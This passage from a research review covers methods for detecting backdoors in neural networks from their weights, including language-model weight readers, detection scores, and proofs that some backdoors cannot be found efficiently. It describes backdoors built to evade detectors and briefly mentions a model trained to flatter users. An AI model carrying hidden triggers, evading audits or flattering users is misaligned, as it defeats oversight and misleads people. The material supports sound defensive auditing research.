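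Diff Interpretation Tuning, a related method that Goel, Kim and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own weight changes in ordinary language. According to Bulut, the descriptions can include behaviour that appears only after a trigger, but Khilar reports that the method recovered the trigger itself in none of 100 cases. The method also requires running the suspect model, so it is not input-free, and an auditor would be relying on the model's description of itself.

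### Reading the suspect alone

Without the original model, the auditor has to distinguish the backdoor from everything else the model learned. Kabra and colleagues tested whether a language model can do this for very small transformers. Each transformer had one layer, two attention heads and about 2,000 parameters, excluding embeddings, and assigned four-token sequences to one of ten classes. The language model was a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, which received each row of the transformer's weight matrices as if it were a token of text.

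The reader trained on about 4,400 targets, some normal and others with deliberate faults such as dead neurons or noisy weights. It learned to answer 17 set questions about them, such as whether the attention weights were unusually large. None of these targets had a backdoor, but in some, one token pushed the answer towards a particular class wherever it appeared, which is very similar to a simple trigger. The test therefore used backdoors the reader had not seen, but their structure was not entirely unfamiliar to it.

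Kabra and colleagues combined the answers to 13 questions into one score to look for backdoors. When the trigger was always the first token, the AUROC averaged 0.93 over five runs, and the method could detect 94% of the backdoored models while wrongly flagging 20% of the clean ones. On a mixture of four types of backdoor, the AUROC was 0.81. The table compares the reader with a statistic that measures how strongly a target's OV weights can carry information through attention.

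| Type of backdoor | OV statistic | Language-model reader |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the first position | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Designed to evade statistical detectors | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger at the last position | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Weakly trained | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The targets make their prediction at the last position, so attention has to carry information about a trigger at the first position there, which strengthens the OV weights. A statistic based on those weights misses a trigger that is already at the last position, because attention doesn't have to move anything. The reader does slightly worse than the statistic on the first type but much better on the last two, which makes it a reasonable choice for an auditor who doesn't know what to expect.

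A false-positive rate of 20% would make the method hard to use for screening. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 have a backdoor. At these rates, an auditor would flag about nine of the 10, along with 198 clean models, so fewer than one in 20 flagged models would have a backdoor. At the rates from Bulut's main test, where the auditor also had the original model, more than a quarter of flagged models would have one.

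Kabra and colleagues trained a simulator before they trained the detector. After about 2,000 training steps, the simulator's accuracy at multiplying a weight matrix by a vector jumped from about 10% to 92%. It still couldn't compose a whole forward pass in one step, so simulating one run of a target took five calls.

This training in simulation made some backdoors easier to detect and others harder. A detector that started from the simulator reached 0.97 on triggers at the first position, but only 0.57 on triggers at the last position and 0.50 on weakly trained backdoors. Kabra and colleagues conclude that their reader detects statistical correlates of backdoors rather than the mechanism. They also expect feeding in raw weights this way to become impractical beyond a few million parameters.

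General-purpose language models can sometimes read weights without special training. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* describes a 2026 report by Takehi and colleagues, who call this ability weight-space programming. GPT-6 Astra identified the game a small network had learned to play. It also raised Qwen3.5-0.8B's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of that model's weights. But it could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models had learned to flatter users. It could tell after seeing the models' attention patterns, which exist only once a model has run on a prompt.

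*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 could read the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude received all the weights as text, with no tools and no way to run the network. It was good at calculations that used the first and last layers. For example, it correctly inferred that one network had stopped training after about three steps.

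Claude was much less reliable about what a network was for. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images, has separate outputs for vehicles and animals. When the researcher rearranged those outputs, Claude still found the two groups, but it named the classes as if they were in the usual order, so all nine pairs that it interpreted were wrong. It also mistook a satellite photograph classifier with 99.57% accuracy for an animal classifier, and called its output for trees "frog".

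Claude was 70% confident that the satellite network recognised animal photographs. Much of such an answer came from familiarity with well-known datasets, but an auditor could easily mistake it for an analysis of the weights. GPT-6 Astra's task in Bulut's experiment was easier because the script had already translated the weight changes into words from the model's vocabulary. The image study used mostly single runs, tested no backdoors and didn't give Claude even a calculator, so it doesn't show what a language model could do with better tools.

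### What can be proved?

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient method. Other researchers have since extended the idea beyond networks with one hidden layer. Khilar cites a 2026 result by Choudhary and colleagues for pretrained image models, showing that no efficient method can find the backdoor in the parameters. Kabra and colleagues cite work by Draguns and colleagues (2024) on language models with backdoors that no efficient method can trigger without the secret, so running such a model on many prompts would not reveal the backdoor either.

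An attacker who can only poison the training data has less freedom. The model has to learn the rule for recognising the trigger from the poisoned examples, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. Khilar describes an argument by Kaneko (2026) that someone with full access to the model can reconstruct any rule that training can learn. This is encouraging for auditors, but it doesn't give them a practical method for a large language model.

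Proofs can also guarantee some of what a model does. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to pick the largest number in a list and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. The simplest proof involves running the model on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer. A shorter proof uses an explanation of the weights to cover many inputs at once, but the accuracy it guarantees is usually lower.

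Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that matched the model more faithfully gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure accumulated. A proof has to allow for the worst combination of these errors, even if they nearly always cancel out. Interference weights could cause the same difficulty in a language model, since a proof has to account for a large weight even if it usually has no effect.

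Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later applied the approach to small networks that learn the multiplication table of a mathematical group. For one group, they used their explanation to guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time needed to check every input.

A proof of a model's average accuracy covers inputs that nobody has tried, which is what an auditor wants, but it can't rule out a backdoor. A model proven correct on 99.9% of inputs could still misbehave on the other 0.1%, and a four-token trigger would appear in a far smaller share of random inputs than that. To rule out a backdoor, the proof would have to limit the model's behaviour on every input.
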